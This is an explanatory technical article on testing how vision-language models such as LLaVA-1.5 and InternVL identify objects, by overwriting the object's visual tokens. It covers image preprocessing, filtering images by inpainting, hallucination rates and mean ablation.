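# Removing an object's visual tokens to test how multimodal models identify it

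## How a multimodal model receives an image, and what the ablation test asks

A multimodal language model, or vision-language model, takes an image and text as input and replies in text. It can describe a photograph, answer a question about it, or confirm that it contains a dog. Many open models combine two networks that different groups trained for different purposes: a vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), and a language model, which writes the answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, short for Large Language and Vision Assistant, which is now a common test case for research on the inner workings of such models.

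LLaVA-1.5, the version that most of this research uses, represents a picture as 576 vectors in the language model's input, each corresponding to one small square of the picture. Researchers can therefore take a photograph in which the model correctly names a dog, overwrite the vectors whose squares cover the dog, and ask the model again. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, and Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) repeated it on three models in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*. What the results show depends on how the picture was encoded in the vectors, because each vector is less closely tied to its square than this correspondence suggests.

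### From pixels to visual tokens

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLaVA-1.5, which keeps the original LLaVA's design but upgrades its parts. Suppose we give it a photograph of a dog on a lawn, 640 pixels wide and 480 high.

According to Schaumlöffel and colleagues, the software first pads the image to make it square, then resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Padding adds a blank strip 80 pixels high above the dog photograph and another below it, and resizing shrinks each strip to a height of 42 pixels. The encoder then cuts the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. Each blank strip fills exactly three rows, so 144 of the 576 patches contain no part of the photograph.

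Not every copy of the model pads the image. Neo and colleagues write that LLaVA crops it to a square. The discrepancy may come from the software. Hugging Face, whose library many researchers use to run open models, tells users on its documentation page *LLaVa* to switch padding on if they want to match the original implementation. A user of the company's forum, enhaoz, reported in *image processing is different from the github version* that the Hugging Face copy crops where the original code pads. A central crop of the example would cut 80 pixels from the left and right, and the dog, now at a larger scale, would cover nearly twice as many patches. Cropping could also remove a dog at the edge of the frame entirely.

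The encoder comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give similar vectors to a picture and its caption. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes the image network in LLaVA-1.5 as a vision transformer with 24 layers. It starts with one vector per patch, computed from the patch's pixels and its position in the grid, and updates all the vectors at each layer. *X-LLaVA* (2024) writes the output as a table of 576 rows with 1,024 numbers in each.

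The language model's input vectors are longer, with 5,120 numbers each in the 13-billion-parameter version, so a small network called the adapter converts the image vectors to that length. In the first LLaVA the adapter was a single matrix; in LLaVA-1.5 it has two layers with a nonlinear function between them. It converts each vector separately, so visual token 200 is computed from vector 200 alone.

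A token is one item in the sequence that a transformer processes. In text it is a word or a piece of a word, and the language model looks up a vector for it in a table. A visual token takes the place of such a vector without matching any entry in the table, so nobody can simply decode token 200 and find the word "dog". With $v_1, \dots, v_{576}$ for the visual tokens and $t_1, \dots, t_M$ for the tokens of the question, the language model receives

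$$X = [\,v_1, \dots, v_{576},\; t_1, \dots, t_M\,].$$

The visual tokens come before the question, and in practice a short marker that opens the user's turn comes before them. Each position in the language model can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the question's tokens can draw on the visual tokens, but not the other way around. The content of the visual tokens is therefore the same whether the user asks about the dog or the weather.

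### Why a token at the dog's location need not hold the dog

The adapter keeps positions apart. The encoder does the opposite, through an operation called self-attention. In each layer, every patch vector compares itself with every other patch vector, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted blend of the others to itself. For a single attention head, and leaving out some scaling steps, the update is

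$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\, W z_j, \qquad a_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1,$$

where $z_i$ is the vector of patch $i$, $W$ is a learned matrix and $a_{ij}$ is the weight with which patch $i$ reads patch $j$. If a patch of lawn beside the dog puts a weight of 0.3 on patches of fur, the lawn vector leaves that layer with something of the dog in it. A layer has several such heads, and the next layer starts from vectors that are already blends.

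This blending can extend across much of the image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), the paper that introduced the vision transformer, measured how far attention reaches in each layer. In the lowest layers, some heads already attended to much of the image while others stayed close to their own patch. In the second half of the network, most heads attended widely. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) also found a mix of local and global heads in the lowest layers, but only global heads in the highest.

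The update adds to the old $z_i$ rather than replacing it, so a patch's own content carries through the layers despite the mixing. When Raghu and colleagues compared the final vectors with the input pixels, each vector was most similar to the patch at its own location, although vectors at the border also resembled other parts of the border. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, agree about every layer but the last, which in their account discards spatial information and works like an average over the whole image. This disagreement hardly matters for LLaVA-1.5, because Hugging Face's version takes its vectors from the second-to-last layer by default.

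So a visual token at the dog's location probably holds a good deal of information about the dog, but it may also hold other information, and other tokens may hold some information about the dog. CLIP's training does not ensure that each patch's vector describes that patch, because its objective compares whole images with whole captions. Liu and colleagues then kept the encoder frozen while they trained the rest of LLaVA, so the adapter and the language model had to use the information as CLIP had distributed it. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which of the 576 tokens hold information about the dog.

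### Two hypotheses

Neo and colleagues took two incompatible expectations from earlier work on vision transformers.

On the first view, information about an object stays at the object's location. This view rests on an experiment in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Joseph and Nanda, 2024), which used a vision transformer trained only to assign one label to a whole image. Such a network normally predicts the label from the class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch. Joseph and Nanda instead fed each patch's vector into the final classifier. For a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, the classifier labeled the patches on the cat "cat" and those on the toilet "toilet", so the labels formed a rough map of the scene. Other pictures gave similar maps, with some errors (the middle of a green apple was labeled "bagel"), even though the network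 had not been trained to produce maps.

On the second hypothesis, the language model relies mainly on a few background tokens that summarize the whole image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed that large vision transformers produce a small share of vectors, around 2%, with roughly ten times the usual norm, that is, length. These high-norm tokens sit mostly on uniform background, where a patch looks like its neighbours and its own content is expendable. Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to see what the vectors contained:

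- From an ordinary token, a linear model could recover the token's position in the grid 41.7% of the time, and from a high-norm token 22.8%. Reconstructing the patch's pixels also worked worse from high-norm tokens.
- With one token standing in for the entire image, a classifier named the type of aircraft in a photograph correctly 79.1% of the time from a high-norm token and 17.1% from an ordinary one. On ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs, the gap was much smaller, 69.0% against 65.8%.

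They interpreted this as the network reusing uninformative patches as scratch space for global information. When they gave it a few extra empty tokens, called registers, the high-norm patches disappeared. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later traced the high norms to a small set of neurons.

If a single patch of sky can reveal the type of aircraft, a language model might well name the dog from a patch of lawn. But applying either hypothesis to LLaVA goes beyond the evidence for it. Joseph and Nanda's example comes from a classifier rather than from CLIP. Darcet and colleagues did most of their probing on DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, although they also saw high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP, at the size class that LLaVA uses. The aircraft test also used photographs with one main subject, which are very different from a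 photograph of a small dog in the corner of a garden. The same information could also be in both places, or in a band of patches just around the dog.

### What removing tokens can show

To ablate part of a model is to delete or overwrite it and see what happens to the output. In the experiments on LLaVA, researchers overwrite a chosen set of visual tokens after the adapter and before the language model. Painting over the dog in the photograph would keep it out of all 576 tokens, because the encoder would never process it. Overwriting the dog's tokens after the adapter leaves in place any information about the dog that the encoder has already copied into the lawn's tokens. The ablation therefore tests whether the tokens at the dog's location carry something that the language model cannot get from the remaining tokens.

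That is a question about necessity. A set of tokens is necessary for an answer if the answer fails once they are gone. It is sufficient if the answer survives when only they remain. The two properties come apart easily. Take an invented picture of nine tokens, two on the dog and seven on the lawn, and ask whether there is a dog in it. The encoder may have left the evidence in any of these arrangements:

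| Where the evidence sits | Answer with the dog's tokens overwritten | Answer with only the dog's tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| In the dog's tokens alone | No | Yes |
| In the dog's tokens and again, complete, in one lawn token | Yes | Yes |
| Half in the dog's tokens, half in one lawn token, useless apart | No | No |
| In one lawn token alone | Yes | No |

The first row is the pure form of the localization hypothesis, and the last is the pure form of the high-norm hypothesis. Overwriting only the dog's tokens cannot distinguish the first row from the third, or the second from the fourth. If the model still answers "yes", that would not prove that the dog's tokens hold no information about the dog, because the model could be using a spare copy elsewhere.

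If the model can't identify the dog after the dog's tokens are overwritten, this shows that the lawn's tokens, the only ones left intact, are not sufficient by themselves. It doesn't show whether the dog's tokens would be sufficient on their own. The model might instead fail because overwriting any part of the input disturbs it enough to spoil its answer, so experimenters also overwrite a similar number of tokens elsewhere in the image and compare the results.

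Neo and colleagues overwrote an object's visual tokens and their immediate neighbours in LLaVA-1.5. The model lost most of its correct identifications, including more than 70% of them when it described images freely. Overwriting a comparable number of tokens elsewhere did much less harm. The researchers concluded that information about an object is concentrated at its location in the image, which is evidence against the idea that the model relies mainly on high-norm tokens.

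For most of the images, the result counts against the second and fourth rows of the table but not the third. The ring of neighbouring tokens also makes the result harder to interpret, because some of the evidence may lie just outside the object's outline.

The test requires access to the vectors inside a model, so researchers run it on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that offers its model only through a web service typically accepts pictures and text, not visual tokens, so an outsider can paint over the dog but cannot overwrite the vectors that the adapter passes to the language model. Liu and colleagues published LLaVA's code and trained parameters, and Hugging Face's library lets a user give the language model a sequence of vectors in place of text, which is all the access the overwriting requires.

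## Choosing images and questions that depend on the object

A photograph of an office desk usually contains a keyboard, so a model that reports a keyboard there may be right without having used the keyboard's part of the image. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, trace such reports to word pairings that the language model learned in training, where "keyboard" often follows "office" and "sink" often follows "kitchen". Other parts of the picture can also lead a model to report an object. In an example from *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025), a model reports a baseball glove in a picture that contains none, and while producing the word it attends mostly to a baseball that is there.

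Researchers call it a hallucination when a model reports an object that is absent from the image. The process that produces this error also gives a correct answer when the object is present, so a correct answer alone doesn't show what the model based it on.

This is a problem for the removal test. If researchers overwrite the keyboard's tokens and the model still answers "keyboard", the encoder may have copied information about the keyboard into the desk's tokens, which is what the test is meant to detect. But the model may also have guessed the answer from the desk alone. To rule out such guesses, both main studies erased the object from the picture and kept only the images in which the model then stopped reporting it.

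### Erasing the object from the picture

Both teams started from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined objects from 80 categories.

Neo and colleagues selected simple images from COCO's training set. Each image had to contain fewer than four annotated objects, and the target object had to measure between 1,000 and 2,000 square pixels and be the only one of its kind. They then made a copy of each image with noise over the target, and kept the image only if the model identified the target in the original but not in the copy. This left 4,318 images.

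Schaumlöffel and colleagues instead used COCO's validation images, after making sure that none of their models had been trained on them. This is an improvement because Liu and colleagues built LLaVA's training conversations from COCO photographs, so the model may have been trained on some of the images in the earlier study.

They also corrected COCO's labels with a semi-automatic procedure, because annotators had missed some objects and outlined others roughly. Either error could spoil a removal test. If the photograph contains a second, unlabelled dog, the model can still name a dog after the first one's tokens are removed. If the outline is too tight, some of the dog's tokens remain.

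Schaumlöffel and colleagues next discarded objects that covered less than 0.4% or more than 60% of the image, images with a side shorter than 200 pixels, and targets that shared the image with another object of the same category. That left 6,403 objects in 3,560 images. To erase each object they used LaMa, an inpainting network, which fills a hole in a picture with plausible background. (Elsewhere in the paper they call their inpainter diffusion-based, but LaMa is a convolutional network.)

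They applied the same rule as Neo and colleagues, that a model must be right on the original image and wrong on the edited copy, to three models separately. These were LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion, and InternVL-3.5 with 8 billion, a newer open model that also passes visual tokens through an adapter. They kept only the objects that passed for all three models, which left 2,248 of the 6,403 (35%), in 1,720 images.

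Noise and inpainting can both cause errors. Noise leaves a patch with the object's outline and position, so the model may still answer "keyboard" when there is a keyboard-shaped patch in front of a monitor. The filter would then discard a usable image. The patch might also disrupt the model so much that it stops reporting a keyboard it had only inferred from the desk, and the filter would keep an image it should have discarded. Inpainting with LaMa looks more natural, but the object's shadow can remain, and what LaMa puts in the hole depends on its training.

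*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) uses edited photographs to compare people's descriptions with models'. It lists the inpainter's biases and accidental changes elsewhere in the picture as possible confounds. The researchers therefore remade all their edited images with a very different inpainter, and their main finding held. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used only one inpainter, LaMa.

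*BEAF* (2024) offers another check. This benchmark asks a model the same questions before and after an object is removed. One of its scores requires a correct answer both times, as the two filters do. A separate score covers questions about the other objects in the scene, whose answers should not change. The two filters cover only the target object, so an edit that confused the model about the whole picture could be mistaken for one that removed only the evidence for that object.

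### How large the objects and the sample were

The object sizes that Neo and colleagues give are inconsistent. They equate 1,000–2,000 square pixels with about 2–4% of the image, which is correct for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. But LLaVA-1.5 works at 336 by 336, where those areas are 0.9–1.8% of the image. If the areas refer to the original photographs, as COCO's annotations do, the objects cover only 0.3–0.7% of a 640 by 480 picture. Another conversion in their paper, for larger objects, implies yet another image size.

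Neo and colleagues report an average of 12.6 object tokens, which suggests that their objects were smaller than 2–4%. A square object that covers 2% of LLaVA's grid touches about 19 patches, averaged over its possible positions, and one that covers 4% touches about 34. In the later study, object tokens averaged 8% of all tokens, or about 46 for LLaVA, so the two studies tested objects of quite different sizes.

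Their sample may also have been much smaller than 4,318. Every percentage they publish for LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and yes/no answers is a multiple of 1/39, or of 1/41 in the runs where they overwrote random tokens. For example, 33.33% is 13 out of 39, and 15.38% is 6 out of 39. This pattern would be very unlikely with thousands of images, so they seem to have run these tests on about 40 images from the set. With so few, a single image shifts a result by 2.6 percentage points, and the margin of error can reach plus or minus 15 points. Their percentages for LLaVA-Phi, a related model with a smaller language model, fit larger samples of 1,140 images for descriptions and 488 for yes/no questions.

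### How the form of the question matters

A model that fails to mention a dog in a description might still confirm the dog when asked, so whether it counts as identifying the dog depends on the question. The two studies used four question forms in total.

Neo and colleagues asked the model to describe the image and checked whether the description mentioned the target. This prompt is close to ordinary use and doesn't give away the object's name, but a description can leave out a small object even if the model recognized it. Also, if the software searches only for COCO's exact category name, "couch", it misses "sofa", and a removal that only changes the model's wording is scored as a failure to identify the object. Yang and colleagues avoid this with a dictionary of synonyms for each category.

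Their second form was a yes/no question, "Is there a [o] in this image?", where [o] is the target's name. They looked only at the model's next token and counted changes from "Yes" to "No". This avoids the problem with synonyms, but the question names the object, and a model biased toward "Yes" will often be right.

For the third form, they picked 100 images by hand and wrote a question for each, such as "What is on the bed?". They began the answer with "It is a" so that the next token would normally be the name of an object. They chose questions with one clear answer and avoided objects that the question itself would suggest, such as a pillow on a bed. In their examples, the right answer is a dog on a truck or a bottle below a street sign. A model can hardly guess these from context, so this set addresses the keyboard problem through the choice of scenes as well as through erasing. The set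 is small, and the published percentages for LLaVA-1.5 are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the model answered 90 of the 100 questions correctly before any removal.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues instead told the model to list all objects in the image, choosing only from COCO's categories. They counted an answer as correct if the category's name appeared anywhere in it. A fixed vocabulary makes synonyms unlikely, but a plain text search would find "bear" in "teddy bear" and "car" in "carrot", and all four are COCO categories.

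They preferred the list because it produced fewer hallucinations. To measure this, they put both forms to the models on object-removed images and computed the false positive rate,

$$\mathrm{FPR} = P(\text{model reports the object} \mid \text{object absent}).$$

Across the three models, the rate was 0.56–0.70 for the yes/no question and 0.27–0.45 for the list. When asked the yes/no question after the researchers had erased a dog, the models still confirmed that a dog was there more often than not. The yes/no rate is probably higher partly because agreeing takes one word, while the list requires the model to pick the dog out of 80 categories.

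The list also has a drawback. The model can name the objects in any order, which spreads the probability of each name over many positions. Schaumlöffel and colleagues therefore went back to the yes/no question in a later experiment that compares probabilities rather than answers.

### How often models report what is missing

In 2026, researchers measured similar errors on other edited images, in some cases using much newer models. The table shows the share of answers that reported the missing thing as present.

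| Study | Models | What was missing | Question | Reported as present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B, InternVL-3.5 8B | One object per image | Yes/no | 56–70% |
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | The same three | One object per image | List | 27–45% |
| Yang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Objects that models tend to report anyway | Yes/no | 52.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B | The same | Description | 68.6% |
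| Yang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 13B | The same | Yes/no | 69.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 13B | The same | Description | 67.9% |

Yang and colleagues wanted images that fool models. They masked an object in a COCO photograph, ran an object detector, and repeated the masking until the detector found nothing, because a single pass often left parts of the object visible. A model then described each edited image ten times, and they kept the image if at least five descriptions mentioned the missing object. The final set has about 800 images that met this condition for several models. Selecting images this way leads to high rates of models reporting the missing object, especially in descriptions, which were the basis for the selection.

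Even so, the smaller LLaVA's yes/no rate on this set is slightly below the range that Schaumlöffel and colleagues found on images chosen without regard to hallucination. The question's wording may explain the difference, since Yang and colleagues asked whether there was "any visible" object of the kind. Alternatively, a mask may make the object's absence more obvious than inpainting does.

The closest evidence for newer models concerns missing parts rather than whole objects. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited 118 photographs to remove a part the object normally has, such as an aeroplane's engines. They asked ten models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

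On the unedited photographs, the models correctly reported the part at least 93% of the time. On the edited ones, where the part was missing, they still reported it in 24.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 55.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of cases. These rates count "hard to see" as well as "clearly visible" answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "hard to see" in 39.8% of cases and "clearly visible" in only 16.1%, the lowest "clearly visible" share of the ten models. When Guo and colleagues told the models that an object detector had found nothing, most of them reported the missing part less often, but the lowest rate was still 17.8%.

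These rates don't apply to whole objects. Guo and colleagues hand-picked difficult images, and they expect models to notice a missing toothbrush in a bathroom more easily than missing engines on an aeroplane. Still, the results don't justify skipping the filter when repeating the removal test on a newer model.

### A baseline that should have been 100%

Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept only objects that all three models identified in the original image, so with no tokens overwritten, each model should have listed the target in 100% of cases. Instead, LLaVA-1.5 7B listed it in 58.1%, the 13B version in 65.3% and InternVL in 83.3%.

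A baseline measured on a larger, unfiltered set is an unlikely explanation, because almost all the reported classification percentages correspond to whole numbers of objects out of 2,248 (58.10%, for instance, is 1,306 objects).

If the false positive rates come from all 6,403 objects, the filter also can't have used the yes/no question while the evaluation used the list. One of the models answered yes for 70% of the erased objects. The filter would have removed all of those, leaving at most 30%, or about 1,920 objects, but 2,248 remained.

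The filter also cannot have used the same list prompt with the same scoring, because the baseline would then be 100%. The appendix by Schaumlöffel and colleagues gives the wording of the list prompt, the yes/no question and a request for the object's position, but does not specify which test did the filtering. The same uncertainty applies to their repetition on Pascal VOC, another collection of labelled photographs, where the same procedure left 1,957 objects and the baselines were 73.4%, 83.0% and 97.1%.

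The mismatch has two consequences. First, a drop in this study has to be compared with a starting point of 58%, 65% or 83%, not 100%. Second, the filter shows only that the object's pixels mattered for the question used in the filter. A model that failed that question on the edited image might still include the object in a list, so some of the correct answers in the evaluation may rest on context.

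### What the selection does to the result

Keeping only images in which erasing the pixels defeats the model makes a large effect of token removal likely from the start. Take all the objects that a model identifies in the original images. Let $q$ be the share that it no longer identifies once their pixels are gone, which are the objects that the filter keeps. If token removal causes a loss rate of $L_{\text{kept}}$ among these and $L_{\text{rest}}$ among the others, the loss rate for all of them is

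$$L = q\,L_{\text{kept}} + (1-q)\,L_{\text{rest}}.$$

The loss rate among the other objects is probably low, because the model names them even when the picture contains no trace of them. Suppose, for illustration, that $q$ is 0.4, $L_{\text{kept}}$ is 75% and $L_{\text{rest}}$ is 5%. The loss rate for all objects is then 33%. A study that reports 75% would overstate the rate for objects in general by more than a factor of two, even though the figure is correct for its own images. The published loss rates are all values of $L_{\text{kept}}$.

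This selection does not make the experiment circular, because overwriting the dog's tokens, unlike erasing its pixels, leaves in place whatever the encoder has copied into the lawn's tokens. The filter keeps only cases where the model is right with the intact image and wrong with the object erased. Its accuracy on these cases after token removal can fall anywhere from 0 to 100%. If the model still names the dog after its tokens are overwritten, context is an unlikely explanation, because context wasn't enough when the dog's pixels were gone. The evidence must then have survived in tokens that the researchers left alone.

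A failure is harder to interpret because some images pass the filter when the model was already close to changing its answer. On those images, almost any disturbance could change it. Yang and colleagues guard against this by collecting ten answers per image, whereas the filters in the two removal studies, as described, compare one original with one edited copy. Researchers have to overwrite other tokens in the same images to find out how much of the loss is due to fragile answers, as both removal studies did.

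The filter also changes which kinds of scenes remain. Yang and colleagues found that the objects models most often reported after masking included sinks in bathrooms, boats at the waterfront and trains on railways. A filter against hallucination discards many of these pairs of object and scene. A model may well use the tokens of both the train and the rails to identify a real train on a railway, but the removal studies contain few images that could show how much each contributes.

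## Finding the object's tokens and replacing them

Each image that passes the filter has an annotator's outline of the object on the original photograph. To overwrite the object's tokens, researchers need to convert this outline into a list of the visual tokens that cover the object after the software resizes the photograph and cuts it into patches. Errors in this conversion are easy to miss because the model answers fluently whichever tokens the researchers overwrite.

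Researchers also have to choose what to replace the tokens with, because the language model needs a vector at every position and no vector simply means "nothing here".

### From an outline to a list of tokens

The descriptions by Neo and colleagues and Schaumlöffel and colleagues together give this procedure for LLaVA-1.5:

1. Take the object's mask, a copy of the photograph in which every pixel is marked as object or background. Transform it exactly as the software transforms the photograph, with the same padding or cropping and the same resizing to 336 by 336 pixels.
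2. Lay the grid of 24 by 24 tokens over the transformed mask, so that each token covers 14 by 14 pixels.
3. Select every token whose square contains at least one pixel of the object. Counting from zero, the token in row $r$ and column $c$ has the number $24r + c$.
4. If the experiment calls for it, add one or two rings of neighbouring tokens (a buffer) or strip one or two rings from the edge of the selection.
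5. Run the unedited photograph through the encoder and the adapter, then overwrite the selected vectors.
6. Ask the question again and compare the answer with the one the model gave before the overwriting.

Suppose a photograph is 640 pixels wide and 480 high, and a rectangular object lies between x = 200 and x = 260 and between y = 200 and y = 230, measured from the top left corner. Padding adds 80 pixels above the photograph, which moves the object to between y = 280 and y = 310 in a 640 by 640 square. Resizing multiplies all coordinates by 336/640, or 0.525, which puts the object between x = 105 and x = 136.5 and between y = 147 and y = 162.75. Dividing these by 14 gives 7.5 to 9.75 across and 10.5 to 11.6 down. The object therefore touches six tokens in columns 7–9 and rows 10–11, numbered 247–249 and 271–273.

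| Tokens to overwrite | Columns | Rows | Tokens | Tokens outside the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 7–9 | 10–11 | 6 | 0 |
| With a one-token buffer | 6–10 | 9–12 | 20 | 14 |
| With a two-token buffer | 5–11 | 8–13 | 42 | 36 |

The position numbers count only visual tokens, so a researcher editing the full input sequence has to add the number of text tokens before the image.

When a buffer is added around a small object, most of the overwritten tokens lie outside the object. In the study by Neo and colleagues, the average number of overwritten tokens rose from 12.6 without a buffer to 33.4 with one ring and 60 with two, so on average 62% and 79% of them lay outside the object. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used larger objects, for which the shares were about 43% and 62%.

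The selected tokens cover some background even without a buffer. In the example, the object fills only 42% of the 1,176 pixels in the six tokens' squares. A stricter rule, which selects a token only if the object fills more than half of its square, would select only token 272 and leave more than half of the object's area in tokens that aren't replaced. The one-pixel rule is safer for testing whether evidence survives elsewhere, because it replaces every token whose square contains any part of the object.

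Stripping rings, or erosion, works badly on small objects. The selection in the example is two rows high, so stripping one ring removes all six tokens and leaves nothing to overwrite. The model then receives the intact image and gives its original answer. In the study by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, stripping one ring reduced the average selection from 8% of all tokens to 3%, and stripping two reduced it to 1%. Unless researchers exclude objects whose selection is empty, an average over eroded masks includes some runs without any ablation.

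### When the mask and the image go through different transforms

If the software crops the photograph instead of padding it, as some copies of LLaVA do, it cuts 80 pixels from the left and right and multiplies the remaining coordinates by 0.7. The same object then covers columns 6–8 and rows 10–11, or tokens 246–248 and 270–272. Its right edge falls on the border between columns 8 and 9, so under the one-pixel rule a rounding error of one pixel would add column 9.

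If a researcher pads the image when preparing the mask but the model crops it, the researcher would overwrite column 9, which contains only background, and leave column 6, which contains a third of the object. The model might then still name the object, which would look like evidence that the encoder had copied information about the object into the background tokens.

A one-token buffer would hide this mistake, because it extends the selection to columns 6–10. The error is larger away from the centre of the photograph. An object between 90 and 110 in both directions falls in columns 3–4 and rows 6–7 after padding, but in columns 0–1 and rows 4–5 after cropping. Even a two-token buffer around the wrong tokens would leave column 0 intact. In a study with misaligned masks, buffers would therefore increase the loss partly because they make up for the misalignment. To rule this out, a researcher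 can draw the selected squares on the processed image that the encoder receives and check whether they cover the object.

In *Ablate-to-Validate*, Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna (2026) use one of their replacement tests to check the code itself. They study "thought tokens", vectors that some models generate as an intermediate step before answering, and first replace each vector with an exact copy of itself. If the results change, the replacement code has a bug. The same check works for visual tokens, but it cannot detect a misplaced mask, because overwriting any token with itself changes nothing.

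### Models without one token per patch

LLaVA-1.5 is an easy case because it has one token per patch and a grid of fixed size. InternVL-3.5, the third model that Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested, has neither. Its software makes a 448-by-448-pixel thumbnail of the whole photograph and cuts an enlarged version into tiles of the same size. The number of tiles depends on the photograph's size and shape, up to a limit of six set by the researchers. The encoder processes the thumbnail and each tile separately. The model then merges every 2-by-2 block of encoder vectors into one token, so the thumbnail and each tile have 16 by 16 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels.

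Suppose the software squeezes the example photograph into the square thumbnail and also stretches a copy to 1,344 by 896 pixels, which it cuts into three tiles across and two down. The object now appears twice. In the thumbnail, it touches two columns and two rows, or four tokens. In the enlarged copy, it straddles the border between two tiles and touches three tokens in one and twelve in the other. The researcher has to overwrite 19 tokens in three grids. A one-token buffer would also reach into the two tiles below.

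The width of a buffer also differs between the two views. One ring is a sixteenth of the picture's width in the thumbnail but a forty-eighth in a row of three tiles. The published averages reflect this difference, with the first ring raising the share of overwritten tokens from 13% to 23% in the thumbnail but only from 10% to 14% in the tiles.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also overwrote the object's tokens in one view at a time. The table shows how often InternVL still listed the object.

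| Object tokens overwritten in | Object identified | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither view | 83.3% | – |
| The tiles only | 76.7% | −6.6 |
| The thumbnail only | 73.8% | −9.5 |
| Both views | 33.2% | −50.1 |

InternVL depends heavily on the object's tokens, but it has a second set of them that it can use when those in the thumbnail are replaced. A researcher who knew only about the thumbnail would have wrongly concluded that the object's tokens matter little to the model.

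For identification, the two views seem mostly redundant, although Schaumlöffel and colleagues interpret the result as strong synergy rather than redundancy. When the object's tokens have been removed from both views, restoring those in the tiles brings back 40.6 points and restoring those in the thumbnail brings back 43.5. If the views held separate evidence, restoring both should bring back about 84 points, or at least as many as the scale allows, but it brings back only 50.1. Each view therefore seems to hold most of the evidence, and the second adds 7 to 10 points. The loss from removing a single view was greater for small objects, where the finer detail of the tiles should help most.

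Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, raises another difficulty, because the size of its token grid varies with the size of the photograph. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, a different group from LLaVA's authors, applied the same procedure to LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. They number the tokens row by row, so that the token in row $r$ and column $c$ has the number

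$$i = rW + c,$$

where $W$ is the number of columns. In LLaVA-1.5, $W$ is always 24. In Qwen2.5-VL, the researcher has to look up the grid's dimensions for each image. The token in row 7 and column 7 is number 175 on a grid 24 columns wide and number 168 on a grid of 23. A wrong value of $W$ shifts the selection further with every row, so it turns a compact object into a slanted strip.

The two models' rings also differ in width. On 614 photographs of household objects, the target object's tokens made up 4.9% of all tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and 4.2% in Qwen2.5-VL. Adding one ring raised these shares to 9.5% and 6.7%. Stripping one ring from the selection left 36% of its tokens in LLaVA but 53% in Qwen. A finer grid in Qwen would produce both differences, since each ring would then be a thinner band of the photograph. Results "with a one-token buffer" therefore cover different areas of the image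 in the two models.

### Overwriting with an average token

Both removal studies used mean ablation, which overwrites every selected token with the same average vector. Let $S$ be the set of selected tokens and $v_i$ the original vector of token $i$. The language model then receives

$$v'_i = \begin{cases} \bar v & \text{if } i \in S,\\ v_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \bar v = \frac{1}{576\,K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{576} v_i^{(k)},$$

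where $v_i^{(k)}$ is token $i$ of the $k$-th image in a separate collection. Neo and colleagues averaged over the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, or 28.8 million tokens for LLaVA-1.5. Schaumlöffel and colleagues also used ImageNet's validation set. They put the average in place before the language model adds information about each token's position, so the overwritten tokens keep their places in the sequence.

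The average is the same for every photograph, so it can't contain anything about the dog in this one. Neo and colleagues also chose it to preserve the norm, or length, of the visual tokens and to keep the replacement within the range of vectors that the model normally receives. Visual tokens typically have a much larger norm than text tokens, and a replacement of very different length could disturb the model regardless of what information it removed.

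An average doesn't generally preserve length, however. Take two vectors, (3, 4) and (3, −4), each of length 5. Their average is (3, 0), which has length 3. The parts that point in opposite directions cancel, while the part that they share remains. For any set of $n$ vectors,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert v_i\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar v\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert v_i-\bar v\rVert^2 .$$

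In the example, this is 25 = 9 + 16. The more the tokens differ, the shorter their average is. It is shorter than their average length unless they all point in the same direction. Tokens from 50,000 different photographs don't, so $\bar v$ is shorter than a typical visual token. How much shorter depends on how large a part the tokens share, which anyone with the model can measure.

The short length of $\bar v$ may not do much harm. The language model in LLaVA-1.5 rescales every vector to a standard size before each layer processes it, so a short vector isn't necessarily a weak signal. But each layer adds its output to the unscaled vector, and the same addition changes a short vector more than a long one. A researcher could remove any effect of the short length by multiplying $\bar v$ by a constant to give it a typical length.

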